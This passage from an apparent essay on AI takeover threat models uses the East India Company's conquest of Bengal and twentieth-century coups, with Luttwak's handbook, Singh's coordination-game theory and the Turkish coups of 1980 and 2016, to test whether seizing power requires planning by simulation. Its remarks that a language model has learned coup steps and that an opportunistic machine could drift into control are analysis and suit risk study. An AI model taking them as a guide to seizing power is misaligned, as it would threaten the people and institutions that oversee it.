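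Child had ships, soldiers and a plan to hold a fortified port, all of which the Company used successfully seventy years later. But he had no ally inside the Mughal government and no income from Indian land, and the empire he attacked was still united. The Company lost the war, but the peace let one of his agents, Job Charnock, return to a village on the Hugli river that grew into Calcutta, the Company's future capital.

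By 1757 the empire had broken up. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his descendants fought over the throne. Provincial governors, called nawabs, turned their offices into hereditary kingdoms. The Persian ruler Nadir Shah sacked Delhi in 1739, and during the 1740s Maratha cavalry from western India raided Bengal almost every year. A nawab of Bengal could no longer expect an imperial army to rescue him. European armies had also acquired better muskets, bayonets and faster-firing field guns.

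The Company had spent those years acquiring legal rights. In 1698 it bought the position of *zamindar* over Calcutta and two neighbouring villages. *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) defines a zamindar as a regional Mughal revenue farmer who also had administrative, judicial and police duties. (A revenue farmer collects taxes for a ruler and keeps a share.) The Company was therefore collecting taxes under Mughal law, on a very small scale, two generations before it collected them from all of Bengal.

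In 1715 the Company sent an embassy under John Surman to ask the emperor Farrukhsiyar for more grants. Surman took presents worth 200,000 rupees and a large file of precedents. The Company's Madras office had copied out grants going back to the 1640s, and Surman apparently also had accounts of two earlier embassies, an English one that had failed fifteen years before and a Dutch one that had done better. According to Stern, the embassy faced two years of delays, during which it spent more each month than Calcutta spent on its garrison. Surman was about to leave with nothing when the emperor agreed, supposedly because the embassy's surgeon had cured him of an illness. The directors in London called this "a very lucky accident".

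The grant of 1717 made Bengal much more valuable to the Company. Srivastava reports that a decade later Bengal supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade. The grant also caused a quarrel with the nawabs, because employees used the Company's exemption from customs duties for their private trade.

### What Dupleix and Bussy had shown

The most important precedent came from the Company's French rival. Joseph-François Dupleix governed the French settlement at Pondicherry, in south-eastern India, from 1742. His forces included Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, whom the French armed and drilled in the European way. In 1746 perhaps a thousand French troops and sepoys drove off an army about ten times as large. It belonged to the nawab of the Carnatic, the region around Pondicherry and Madras.

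Rival claimants were soon fighting over the thrones of the Carnatic and Hyderabad, a much larger state inland. Dupleix lent his soldiers to one claimant in each state. When his candidates won, they rewarded the French with money and land. His officer Charles de Bussy marched to Hyderabad in 1751 with about 300 Europeans and 2,000 sepoys. The ruler they were escorting died on the way, so Bussy put another member of the ruling family on the throne and stayed to protect him. In 1753 the new ruler gave the French the revenue of several coastal districts to pay for Bussy's troops.

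So a small European force could choose an Indian ruler, make him dependent on it, and pay its soldiers from the taxes he collected. Those taxes also paid for more soldiers, who could then support another claimant to a throne.

Dupleix built his method from existing practices. Disputed successions were common in Mughal politics, and outsiders with soldiers had long sold their help. Peasants in northern India had hired themselves out as fighters for centuries, and Mughal rulers had often paid commanders by assigning them a district's tax revenue. Dupleix added European drill and put the steps in order.

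The British copied Dupleix almost at once by supporting the other claimant in the Carnatic. Robert Clive, who had come to Madras as a clerk, made his name in 1751 by seizing the town of Arcot with about 500 men, most of them sepoys, and holding it through a siege of about seven weeks. He had several years' practice at this kind of war before he went to Bengal. Dupleix's employers thought his wars cost too much and recalled him in 1754.

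### Plassey

In June 1756 the new nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. He objected to the Company's unauthorised fortifications, its abuse of customs passes and its protection of a man he wanted to arrest. The Company's council at Madras sent Clive north with a fleet under Admiral Charles Watson. Part of this force was available only because Britain had sent it to fight the French. Clive retook Calcutta in January 1757, and in February the nawab signed a treaty restoring the Company's privileges.

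Clive could have stopped there, but he and Watson captured the French settlement in Bengal in March, and in April they learned of a conspiracy at the nawab's court. The conspirators included Mir Jafar, a senior general, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers. The bankers mattered because they advanced money to landholders when taxes were due, moved the revenue to Delhi by bills of exchange, and largely controlled the mint. They had also helped overthrow a nawab in 1740, when Siraj ud-Daulah's grandfather, Alivardi Khan, then deputy governor of Bihar, killed him in battle and took his place.

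Dalrymple describes Plassey as a "palace coup" in *The Anarchy* (2019). According to the Lowy Institute's review, he writes that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to remove the nawab. Seen from Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, a general and some bankers were replacing an unpopular ruler for the second time in seventeen years. This time they had hired foreign troops, as claimants in the south had done since 1749.

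The plot nearly failed because of the merchant Omichund, who had acted as a go-between. He threatened to reveal it unless he received a large payment, £300,000 by the historian Macaulay's account. Clive had two treaties with Mir Jafar drawn up, a real one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that promised him his money. The British showed Omichund the red one. Watson refused to sign the false treaty, so someone forged his signature. Omichund kept quiet and learned the truth after the battle.

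The coloured paper may have been Clive's own idea, but deceiving an accomplice with a false document is a very old trick. It still required Clive to imagine what Omichund would believe and what he would do if he discovered the deception, which takes more than a habit of seizing the next opportunity.

The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Historians usually put Clive's force at about 3,000 men, including some 2,000 sepoys, and the nawab's at about 50,000. Mir Jafar and two other commanders held most of the nawab's army out of the fight. Clive had not been sure they would. Two days earlier he had voted with the majority of his officers to wait, and then changed his mind. During the battle he meant to hold his position until night, but a rainstorm soaked the nawab's gunpowder and one of Clive's officers advanced without orders. Clive went to reprimand him and ended up leading the attack.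 About 20 of the Company's men were killed.

Mir Jafar became nawab. He had promised the Company 10 million rupees, or more than £1 million, and the position of zamindar over a large area south of Calcutta. Clive personally received £234,000.

### From choosing nawabs to collecting taxes

The Company had not yet decided to govern Bengal. The nawab owed it more than he could pay, and in 1760 its officials replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave the Company the revenue of three districts to support its army. Bussy had made the same bargain in Hyderabad.

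Mir Qasim was far more capable than the Company wanted. He moved his capital away from Calcutta and hired officers to train his infantry in European methods. When the Company's men refused to pay duties on their private trade, he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed their advantage over Indian merchants. War followed in 1763. The Company defeated him and brought back Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed, although the family had helped to replace earlier nawabs.

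He then allied himself with the ruler of Awadh, the state to the west, and the emperor Shah Alam II. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops, some 850 of them Europeans, met an army usually put at 40,000 or more. This time the Company had no arrangement with the enemy's generals. It won, but about 850 of its men were killed or wounded. Buxar is therefore better evidence than Plassey that the Company's army could win without treachery.

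In August 1765 Shah Alam made the Company *diwan*, or official tax collector, of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. He had little choice, but Pillai notes in *East India Company*, a review of *The Anarchy*, that the Company needed his endorsement more than anyone, because he alone represented something like the law in an age of disorder. Gaining a province this way also had a Mughal precedent. Murshid Quli Khan arrived in Bengal as its diwan in 1700 and had become its virtually independent ruler by 1717.

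In September 1765 Clive told the directors that he expected a gross revenue of 25 million rupees a year. Civil and military costs would take 6 million, the nawab's allowance 4.2 million, and the payment to the emperor 2.6 million. That left 12.2 million rupees, or £1,650,900, as clear profit. For the first few years the Company left most of the collecting to an Indian deputy and his existing officials.

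The Company later extended the arrangement across India through subsidiary alliances, which Richard Wellesley used most heavily as governor-general from 1798 to 1805. A ruler accepted Company troops for his protection, paid for them, took in a British representative at his court, and gave up independent dealings with other powers. If he fell behind on payments, the Company could take territory instead. Awadh had to hand over about half of its land in 1801. The Company's first major success with the system came in 1798 at Hyderabad, where Bussy had tried it almost fifty years earlier.

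### Did anyone plan the whole?

Historians now disagree about how far ahead anyone was looking, and whether the directors in London wanted an Indian state. Few would accept, in India's case, the historian J. R. Seeley's 1883 remark that the British seemed to have conquered half the world "in a fit of absence of mind", because drawing up two treaties was a deliberate act.

P. J. Marshall, whose books on British Bengal include *East Indian Fortunes* (1976), attributes the conquest mainly to men in India responding to opportunities there. The Company's directors generally wanted peace because wars reduced dividends, but their employees earned modest salaries and made their money from private trade and presents from the rulers they installed. Marshall estimated that British people sent about £15 million home from Bengal between 1757 and 1784. Indian politics gave them openings because nawabs,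 generals and bankers all sought European help against one another.

Distance also made it nearly impossible for London to direct events. A one-way voyage took about five months, so a governor who asked for instructions might wait a year for a reply. The directors learned of Plassey long after Mir Jafar was on the throne. Phillips and Sharman argue that such distances made it much harder for European rulers and managers to control their agents overseas.

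Stern's *The Company-State* argues that the Company had been a form of government well before 1757, collecting taxes, looking after public health, founding colonies and making war. Many people at the time and since have thought instead that the events of 1757 and 1765 turned a trading firm into a strange new hybrid. If Stern is right, the Company needed no sudden change of purpose after Plassey, because it was doing in Bengal what it had already done in Madras, Bombay and Calcutta.

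The directors' letters strongly support this view. Srivastava, who studied the records of 16,740 Company meetings, quotes a 1689 letter in which the directors told the Bombay council that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Two years later they held up the Dutch company as a model because it supported its soldiers from local taxes. Srivastava thinks the evidence complicates the usual story of "accidental and unwilling" rulers.

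The directors wanted the Company to be a nation in India, but they did not know how to achieve this and had no plan for conquering Bengal. They wrote the 1689 letter while a Mughal force was besieging Bombay, and after the defeat they went back to petitions and presents for more than sixty years. Stern has shown that their ambition lasted, which is compatible with Marshall's view that local opportunities determined when and where the Company could act on it.

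Some people did plan further ahead. In 1746 James Mill, a colonel who had spent twenty years in India, proposed to the Holy Roman Emperor conquering Bengal with 1,500 or 2,000 regular soldiers, but nobody acted on his scheme. In October 1756, six months before the conspirators approached the British, the Madras council told the Bengal expedition to use Dupleix's method and look for allies among people who were dissatisfied with the nawab or had claims to his throne. The historian Sushil Chaudhury uses such evidence to argue that the British were the real organisers of the plot and that it would not have succeeded without them. Other historians give the Indian conspirators the leading part. On either account, the British had thought about replacing the nawab before they had a candidate.

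The best evidence of foresight is a letter Clive wrote in January 1759 to William Pitt, the minister running Britain's war. Clive said there would be little difficulty in taking complete possession of Bengal, and that the emperor would consent in return for less than a fifth of the revenue. He had already been offered the office of diwan and declined it. His account matches the settlement of 1765 quite closely, except that he feared so large a territory was too much for a trading company and wanted the nation to take it over. In 1765 the Company took it instead.

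He was much worse at predicting the money. The £1,650,900 a year never became dependable profit, because the army cost far more than he had allowed for and Parliament demanded a share. Drought and then famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. Dalrymple writes that the famine killed perhaps a fifth of the province's people and that the Company's negligence made it worse. ThePrint reports that the Company raised taxes during the famine. By 1772 the Company needed a financial rescue.

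The Company's history bears on premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that carrying out an unfamiliar plan requires counterfactual simulation. The Company reached an outcome without precedent, and as far as the records show, no one had worked out the route in advance. Child had the aim seventy years too early, Mill had no army, and Clive saw the last stage in Bengal only after he had completed the one before it. None of them foresaw an army of 200,000 or the rule of most of India. A chain of steps can therefore lead to a new outcome without anyone simulating the whole chain.

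Simulation may still have been necessary. Each actor reasoned about the next move, sometimes very well, and Clive's dealings with Omichund and Mir Jafar depended on what those men would do days or weeks later. A sceptic could also say that the Company is an example of drift, while the argument was about an agent carrying out a plan. That seems right. A machine that moved from one advantage to the next, as the Company's men did, would not have a catastrophic plan in the sceptic's sense. It could still end up in control, though it would need time and the ability to survive its mistakes. The Company had shareholders, a navy nearby and eventually a government with too much at stake to let it fail.

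### The same steps in other hands

The failures of the Company's rivals make its success look less inevitable. The French used the method first and lost. Britain's navy could reinforce and supply its side better, and Bussy had to leave Hyderabad in 1758 to join a campaign in the south that ended with the loss of Pondicherry. The Dutch tried to intervene in Bengal in 1759, apparently with Mir Jafar's encouragement. They sent about 1,500 European and Malay soldiers up the river, and the Company's troops destroyed this force within a few days of its landing.

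The Company also lost when it tried the Carnatic method elsewhere. In November 1778 its Bombay council sent an army to install a friendly claimant at Poona, the Maratha capital, but the Marathas surrounded the army and forced it to surrender in January 1779. In 1780 Haidar Ali of Mysore and his son Tipu wiped out a Company force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur. According to the Lowy Institute's review, the Company would have been completely defeated if the alliance of Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore had held together. The alliance broke up partly because the Company made separate agreements with its enemies.

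By then Indian rulers knew how the Company operated. Mysore and the Marathas hired European officers, drilled their infantry and bought or cast good artillery. But Indian rulers found it easier to copy the Company than to cooperate against it, and Hyderabad fought alongside the Company when the British conquered Mysore in 1799.

### How Parliament took control

The British state was slower than the Indian states to treat the Company as a danger. Both the state and many of its legislators had an interest in the Company's profits. Dalrymple says that around 40 per cent of members of Parliament were shareholders, but ThePrint says that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held stock or drew Company pay.

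The Company's near-bankruptcy gave Parliament its first real control over it. In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act put a governor-general and council in charge of its Indian territories. McIntosh (2026), in *East India Company and the Regulating Act of 1773*, says the crisis also exposed how limited British oversight in Bengal was. Three of the five people on the new council were sent out from London, and they spent years fighting the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, over almost everything.

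The India Act of 1784 went further by setting up a board of ministers who could overrule the directors on political and military questions. It also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. Wellesley, appointed under that Act, conquered more of India than anyone before him. His wars were usually over before London could intervene. The directors quarrelled with him over the cost, and he left in 1805, but the Company kept most of the territory he had taken.

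Parliament ended all the Company's trade in 1833, leaving it to administer territory. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's lands and army to the Crown in 1858. The Company closed in 1874.

In his August 2026 essay, Dalrymple compares the Company with today's technology firms. History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study* notes that *The Anarchy* spent only a few pages on modern corporations, and he now thinks the book's reassurance that they have no private armies was naive. He concedes that they have neither standing armies nor conquered territory, but argues that they increasingly have attributes of states through lobbying, military contracts and control of things that governments need. His main example is Elon Musk, a private owner who in effect made a military decision in 2022 when he refused to enable Starlink, his satellite internet service,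 near Russian-occupied Crimea. The refusal reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval operation.

This comparison is about people using technology to gain power, not about an AI takeover, and it passes over a legal difference. Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire* summarizes Phillips and Sharman's argument that company-states were neither private merchants nor arms of the state, because rulers gave them sovereign power to wage war and conduct diplomacy. No government has given Starlink that power. A firm that wanted to follow the Company's path would have to take openly, or acquire by stealth, a power that the Company received when it was founded.

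The Week makes the more practical objection that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, while companies so far cannot do the same to governments. Dalrymple partly agrees. He cites China's cancellation of the financial firm Ant Group's share sale in 2020, and an American order that federal agencies stop using the AI company Anthropic's products. But he worries that governments will act too slowly, since Parliament began bringing the Company under control in 1773 and took 85 years to finish. Mughal history suggests that a government can also lose the power to revoke a company's privileges. Aurangzeb could throw the Company out of its trading posts and make it beg to return, but by 1765 his great-great-grandson Shah Alam was living on an allowance from the Company.

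## How coups work: handbooks, theory and two Turkish cases

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove its chief executive. The methods for coups have been written down more explicitly than those for any other kind of seizure of power. Cortés and Clive learned their methods mostly through practice or by watching other people, but someone planning a coup can also read a book about it.

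### Two handbooks

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte published *Technique du coup d'état* in Paris in 1931. He argued that the Bolsheviks won power in October 1917 by a technique that would have worked almost anywhere, whatever its users' aims. In his account, Lenin worried about political conditions in Russia, but Trotsky didn't need to. While the government guarded its ministries, a small group of trained men took over the services the city depended on.

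In *Wolfgang Kapp*, a chapter about a failed German coup, Malaparte used Poland in 1920 to argue against the common view that disorder makes a coup possible. Trotsky's army was outside Warsaw and the Polish government was weak, but no revolution came. Kapp's own case suggests that technique is not enough either. His troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 with little fighting, but workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up within a week.

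In a speech in Copenhagen in 1932, Trotsky ridiculed the claim that his tactics had not depended on conditions in Russia. The Spanish writer de Diego (2017) thinks the book now looks more like a fascinating literary stunt than a rigorous manual.

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is much more systematic. He describes a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest of the state. According to Kirkus Reviews in 1969, he drew on more than 300 coup attempts in 70 countries since 1945. The book covers infiltration, recruitment, deploying forces and planning for the aftermath, but it sets no rigid rules.

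Luttwak also gives three preconditions for a coup. The first is economic backwardness, by which he means, according to the blog The Worthy House, that only a small fraction of the population takes part in politics. Where power is more widely spread, officials are unlikely to take orders from people who have just broken the rules. The second is independence, because capturing the government of a client state achieves little if a foreign power makes the decisions. The third is a political centre that controls the rest of the country. Cortés and Pizarro benefited from such a centre, and the lack of one helped the Maya. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) also considers how vulnerable stable democracies become after prolonged economic distress.

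These books are good evidence that the steps of a coup have precedents. People have described and discussed these steps for decades, so a language model has very probably learned about them from its training data. But the books do not show that their readers succeed. Luttwak (2024), in *Державний переворот*, a Ukrainian edition that includes his remarks from 1979, says people had often told him that plotters used his handbook as a guide, but he knew of only one proven case. That coup went very well at first, then failed with heavy loss of life.

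Governments can read the same books. Luttwak's publisher says his handbook inspired precautions against coups around the world, though the publisher has a commercial interest in saying so.

### Singh's theory: officers want to be on the winning side

Luttwak treats a coup as something like a battle, which the more competent side will usually win. Another common view is that a coup is like an election among a few powerful people, which the more popular side wins. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both views. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Seizing power*, his evidence consists of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups.

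Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so chooses according to what they think others are likely to do (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most officers are neither plotters nor committed loyalists. They don't want to be on the losing side or to have their soldiers kill others from the same army.

According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh uses a version of this game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people prefer different evenings out but would rather go together than separately. Suppose two colonels each command a brigade near the capital. The first would prefer the coup to succeed and the second would prefer it to fail. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the first colonel's listed first.

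| | Second colonel backs the coup | Second colonel backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **First colonel backs the coup** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First colonel backs the government** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

There are two stable outcomes, one with both colonels behind the coup and one with both behind the government. In either, a colonel who switched sides alone would be worse off.

Let *p* be the probability, as the second colonel sees it, that the first will join the coup. The second colonel's expected payoff is 2*p* if he joins and 3(1 − *p*) if he stays loyal. He does better by joining when 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.6. So he will join a coup he dislikes if he thinks his colleague is more than 60 per cent likely to join.

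More realistically, choosing different sides could get both colonels killed. If we change the two zero outcomes to −10 for each colonel, the threshold falls to 52 per cent. The more the colonels fear a split, the less their own preferences matter and the more each one's choice depends on his guess about the other.

This explains why plotters work so hard to make a broadcast. If they privately told each colonel that the coup had succeeded, the second colonel would not know whether the first had received the same message or believed it. If both hear it on national radio, each knows that the other has heard it and is wondering the same thing. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that Twitter is good at spreading information but spreads it privately, which is why he was unsure in 2016 whether social media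 could create common knowledge.

On Singh's theory, the broadcast should also say that the plotters have already won, although plotters often want to explain why their cause is just. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book. The claim is usually false when the plotters make it, but it can become true if officers believe it and act accordingly.

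### The evidence from Ghana, and from rank

Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, according to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They were thinking about their own interests and the soldiers they were responsible for.

In April 1967 a lieutenant named Samuel Arthur led about 120 men against Ghana's ruling military council. They took the radio station and announced that they had seized power. Singh says they came close to succeeding, because senior officers could not tell how much support the plotters had and did little to oppose them. The attempt collapsed when some loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge calls this a strange case for Singh to use, since the officers' loyalty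 seems to have mattered more than the plotters' messaging. But Singh's theory does explain why the plotters got as far as they did.

The lower ranks succeeded in June 1979. Soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was on trial for a mutiny in May, and took him to the radio station. He announced that the ranks had taken over, although troops were still fighting for the generals, who lost by the end of the day.

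That was unusual. Singh divides plotters into generals at the top, majors and colonels in the middle, and captains and below at the bottom, and finds that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have higher rank. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) draws a similar distinction across 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 per cent. Rank and elite membership usually go together, but the paper classes Nasser's 1954 coup in Egypt as an elite coup although he was only a colonel, because he already sat in the ruling junta.

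Generals succeed more often than middle-ranking officers, although the middle-ranking officers command the fighting units and might be expected to do best in a battle. Singh argues that generals can more easily convince other people that the outcome is settled, because they can call a meeting, give orders through the normal channels and control what their subordinates hear. Sutton objects that higher rank may also give an officer more force to use. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, agrees with Singh on this point and argues that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because a general's force consists largely of other people's willingness to obey him.

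Orbach's more serious objection is that Singh relies too much on Ghana and on the period after 1950, and so underestimates ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and for a while some senior officers seemed ready to support them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and even officers who sympathised with the rebels could not openly defy him. In Germany in July 1944, plotters told other officers that the whole army had joined them, but the claim lost credibility when people learned that Hitler was still alive.

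Singh could reply that these cases fit his theory, because a Japanese officer who knew what the emperor wanted also knew what other officers would probably do. That seems right, but it makes the theory less useful as a set of instructions. A plotter has to know whose word will decide the outcome in a particular country, and he can't learn that from a general handbook.

### Turkey in 1980

The Turkish armed forces had plenty of experience intervening in politics. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) counts four successful interventions between 1950 and 2015 and two failed ones, in 1962 and 1963. In 1963, Colonel Talat Aydemir's men announced on Ankara radio that they had taken power, until a loyal officer got into the studio and denied it on air.

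The coup of 1980 was far better organised. In September 1979 General Kenan Evren, the chief of the general staff, ordered a handwritten report on whether the military should remove the government or only warn it. The report recommended preparing for a coup. A second report, in March 1980, recommended acting soon, because lower-ranking officers might otherwise stage their own. The commanders chose a date in July, postponed it when the government survived a challenge in parliament, and then agreed on 12 September.

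State radio announced before dawn that Evren and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie had taken control. They dissolved parliament, detained the main party leaders and extended martial law to the whole country. Hardly anyone resisted that day. In the repression that followed, the junta detained at least a quarter of a million people and hanged dozens.

Conditions that made Evren's coup much easier were already in place when the tanks moved, so he did not have to create them. Twenty provinces had been under martial law, so many people were used to seeing soldiers in charge. Political violence had killed about 5,000 people during the 1970s, and parliament had failed for six months to elect a president. Luttwak's book could help a reader recognise some of these conditions.

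### Turkey in July 2016

The next attempt to seize power by force began at about 10 p.m. on Friday 15 July 2016. Jets flew low over Ankara, and tanks stopped traffic on the bridges in Istanbul. Groups of soldiers attacked or occupied the general staff headquarters, the airport and the national broadcaster. Esen and Gumuscu describe most of the plotters as brigadier generals and colonels. By the next morning their forces were surrendering. They had killed 5 soldiers, 62 police officers and 173 civilians who opposed them, making this by far the bloodiest coup attempt in Turkey's history.

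Many of the steps were the same as in 1980. The plotters used the army's name, took over state television, imposed a curfew and promised to restore order and the constitution. They called themselves the Peace at Home Council, after a slogan of Atatürk's, and earlier juntas had also claimed to be defending his republic. Gareth Jenkins, an analyst quoted in ISDP's *Gareth Jenkins in iNews on the Reasons Why the Turkey Coup Failed* (2016), thought they had planned quite well but were "using a playbook from the 1970s".

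The chief of the general staff led the 1980 coup, but in 2016 the plotters tried to persuade the chief, Hulusi Akar, to join them, and he refused. The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* reports that they held him hostage while their supporters fought other soldiers inside the headquarters. Any officer waiting to see what would happen could therefore find out that the top commander had not joined.

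*Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016) quotes Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who was in Turkey on the night of the 2016 coup attempt, as writing that successful Turkish coups take place within the chain of command. This is true of the 1980 coup but not of the 1960 one, when mainly middle-ranking officers took power and arrested the chief of the general staff. So the 2016 plotters had a successful precedent for going around their superiors, though it proved a poor guide to how their own attempt would go.

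The 2016 coup was also timed worse. Most people were asleep when the 1980 coup began, but in 2016 they were out in the streets or watching television. Turkish prosecutors later said that the plotters had meant to start at 3 a.m. but moved early because they feared discovery. If so, they knew to start while people were asleep but were unable to do it.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had left his hotel on the coast before soldiers came for him there. Just after midnight he spoke to the news channel CNN Türk by video call on a mobile phone, which the presenter held up to the camera. He called the plotters a minority in the armed forces and asked people to go out and resist. Soldiers later took the studio off the air, but by then the public already knew that he was free.

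Luttwak (2016), in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, judged that the plotters had broken the first two rules of a successful coup by leaving the head of government free and loyal forces able to intervene. The plotters had clearly thought of seizing him, since they sent men to his hotel, but the men arrived too late, which shows that plotters can know a step and still fail at it.

Crowds had started to gather before Erdoğan spoke. His party, the AKP, had around 10 million members and held weekly neighbourhood meetings. Esen and Gumuscu report that in one district of Ankara, party workers contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of hearing the news, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the local army base and kept its tanks inside. Imams recited prayers from mosque loudspeakers through the night. Local authorities in Istanbul used 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades. All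 three opposition parties in parliament condemned the coup, although they had good reasons to dislike Erdoğan.

### What the plotters failed to copy

These differences occurred together, so it is hard to single out one as the cause. Esen and Gumuscu admit that we can't know how the coup would have gone with senior generals in charge. DW's *Coup failure* also warns against concluding that the plan must have been careless because it failed.

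People still dispute basic facts about the attempt. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied ordering it. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* cautioned soon afterwards that too little was known to say reliably who started the coup or how they planned it. Some people still think it was a pretext for Erdoğan to gain power. Small Wars Journal (2025) replies that a real coup can also be a useful pretext, and that going into 2016, one forecast had ranked Turkey 11th among the countries most likely to have a failed coup.

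Singh and his critics draw different conclusions from the broadcasts. Orbach says the rebels did what Singh would have recommended and lost anyway, so the emphasis on seizing a television station looks dated. He also thinks the crowds count against Singh's claim that street protest is unlikely to stop a coup. Singh told On the Media that the plotters had handled the broadcasts badly. They made a newsreader read an anonymous statement, and no general appeared on screen. A general who appears risks his life, so viewers can infer that he expects to win. The plotters also left CNN Türk on the air too long.

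If we judge a broadcast's quality only by whether the coup succeeds, the theory can't be proved wrong. Singh's complaint about the missing general avoids this problem, because anyone could have noticed his absence at 1 a.m., before the outcome was known. His point about CNN Türk is weaker, because there were hundreds of other channels and millions of phones.

When Evren announced his coup, Turkey had only one television broadcaster, which was run by the state. The 2016 plotters also followed familiar steps, including a broadcast announcement, but by then people could check other channels. To foresee the problem, the plotters would have had to imagine an officer hearing their announcement, checking another channel and seeing the president. That is a small counterfactual simulation, so the case gives some support to premise 3, that an unfamiliar plan requires such simulation.

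However, the plotters could also have learned from a newer example that one television station was not enough. When the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, it took several channels that supported him off the air. A large, recent collection of precedents can partly replace foresight, but plotters still have to choose the right precedent, and they may not get another chance if they choose wrongly.

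The most important parts of the 1980 coup were probably also the hardest to copy from a description. Evren spent a year making sure that the other commanders agreed with him, which photographs of tanks and soldiers do not show.

### Self-coups and slower takeovers

In a self-coup, a leader in office illegally removes the institutions that limit his power, usually by closing parliament or taking over the courts. President Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992 with the army's support. Self-coups do not count as coups under the definition used here, which requires an attempt to remove the chief executive.

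In 2016 the political scientist Nancy Bermeo distinguished six ways in which people inside a state damage its democracy. She thought ordinary coups, self-coups (which she calls executive coups) and open fraud on election day had become less common. They had given way to promissory coups, subtler manipulation of elections before the vote, and executive aggrandisement. In a promissory coup, the plotters say they are acting to protect democracy and promise elections. In executive aggrandisement, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, often by legal means.

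President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted an old-fashioned self-coup in December 2024. Late on the evening of the 3rd, he declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. Soldiers went to the National Assembly. The opposition leader livestreamed his journey there and asked the public to come too. Staff barricaded the doors, some lawmakers climbed the fence, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

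Unlike the Turkish plotters, Yoon was the lawful commander of the armed forces, announced martial law himself, and took nearly everyone by surprise. But the assembly had the legal power to cancel martial law, and its vote to do so was as public as his speech, which gave every soldier and official a reason to think that others would stop obeying. Some commanders had already been slow to carry out their orders. One worry about people using AI to stage coups is that machines would carry out such orders without delay.

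South Koreans also knew what martial law was for. They had lived under it after a general, Chun Doo-hwan, began his seizure of power in December 1979, and a film about his coup had sold more than 13 million tickets in the year or so before Yoon's announcement. Yoon and the people who stopped him knew his steps from the same history.

Executive aggrandisement is harder to stop in this way. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, was elected president in 1998, and had a new constitution with a stronger presidency a year later. Erdoğan called the 2016 coup attempt a "gift from God". By that October, according to Esen and Gumuscu, the government had dismissed or suspended more than 100,000 state officials and imprisoned nearly a third of them. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved the powerful presidency he had wanted for years.

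Because people did not all have to choose a side on one night, those who would have stood in front of a tank could disagree for months about whether a particular law or dismissal was serious enough to resist, and each could reasonably doubt that the others would join in. The leader could wait to see how people reacted to one step before he took the next.

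## What coup records show about failure and copying

Turkey's coups of 1980 and 2016 are two of several hundred since the Second World War. Political scientists have tried to list them all, including the failures, so these lists can give us a rough failure rate for coups, which we lack for conquests.

### Counting coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides a list that many later researchers use. Its definition of a coup is essentially the one used so far, but it includes only overt attempts, in which somebody visibly moves to take power. Civilian officials can lead the attempt, and nobody has to die. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, counts because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA supported it. Tanzania's removal of the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979 doesn't count because a foreign army did it.

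Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but that would require knowing the plotters' aims, and coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy and freedom.

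Powell and Thyne started with 14 earlier datasets, which listed 2,141 potential coups. After merging matching entries, they had 1,259 alleged coups to check against newspapers and other records. They rejected more than 800 of these. In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened, and in 167 there was only a plot or a rumour. Others were rebel offensives, protests, assassination attempts or self-coups. They then searched the news themselves and found only seven coups that no earlier dataset had included.

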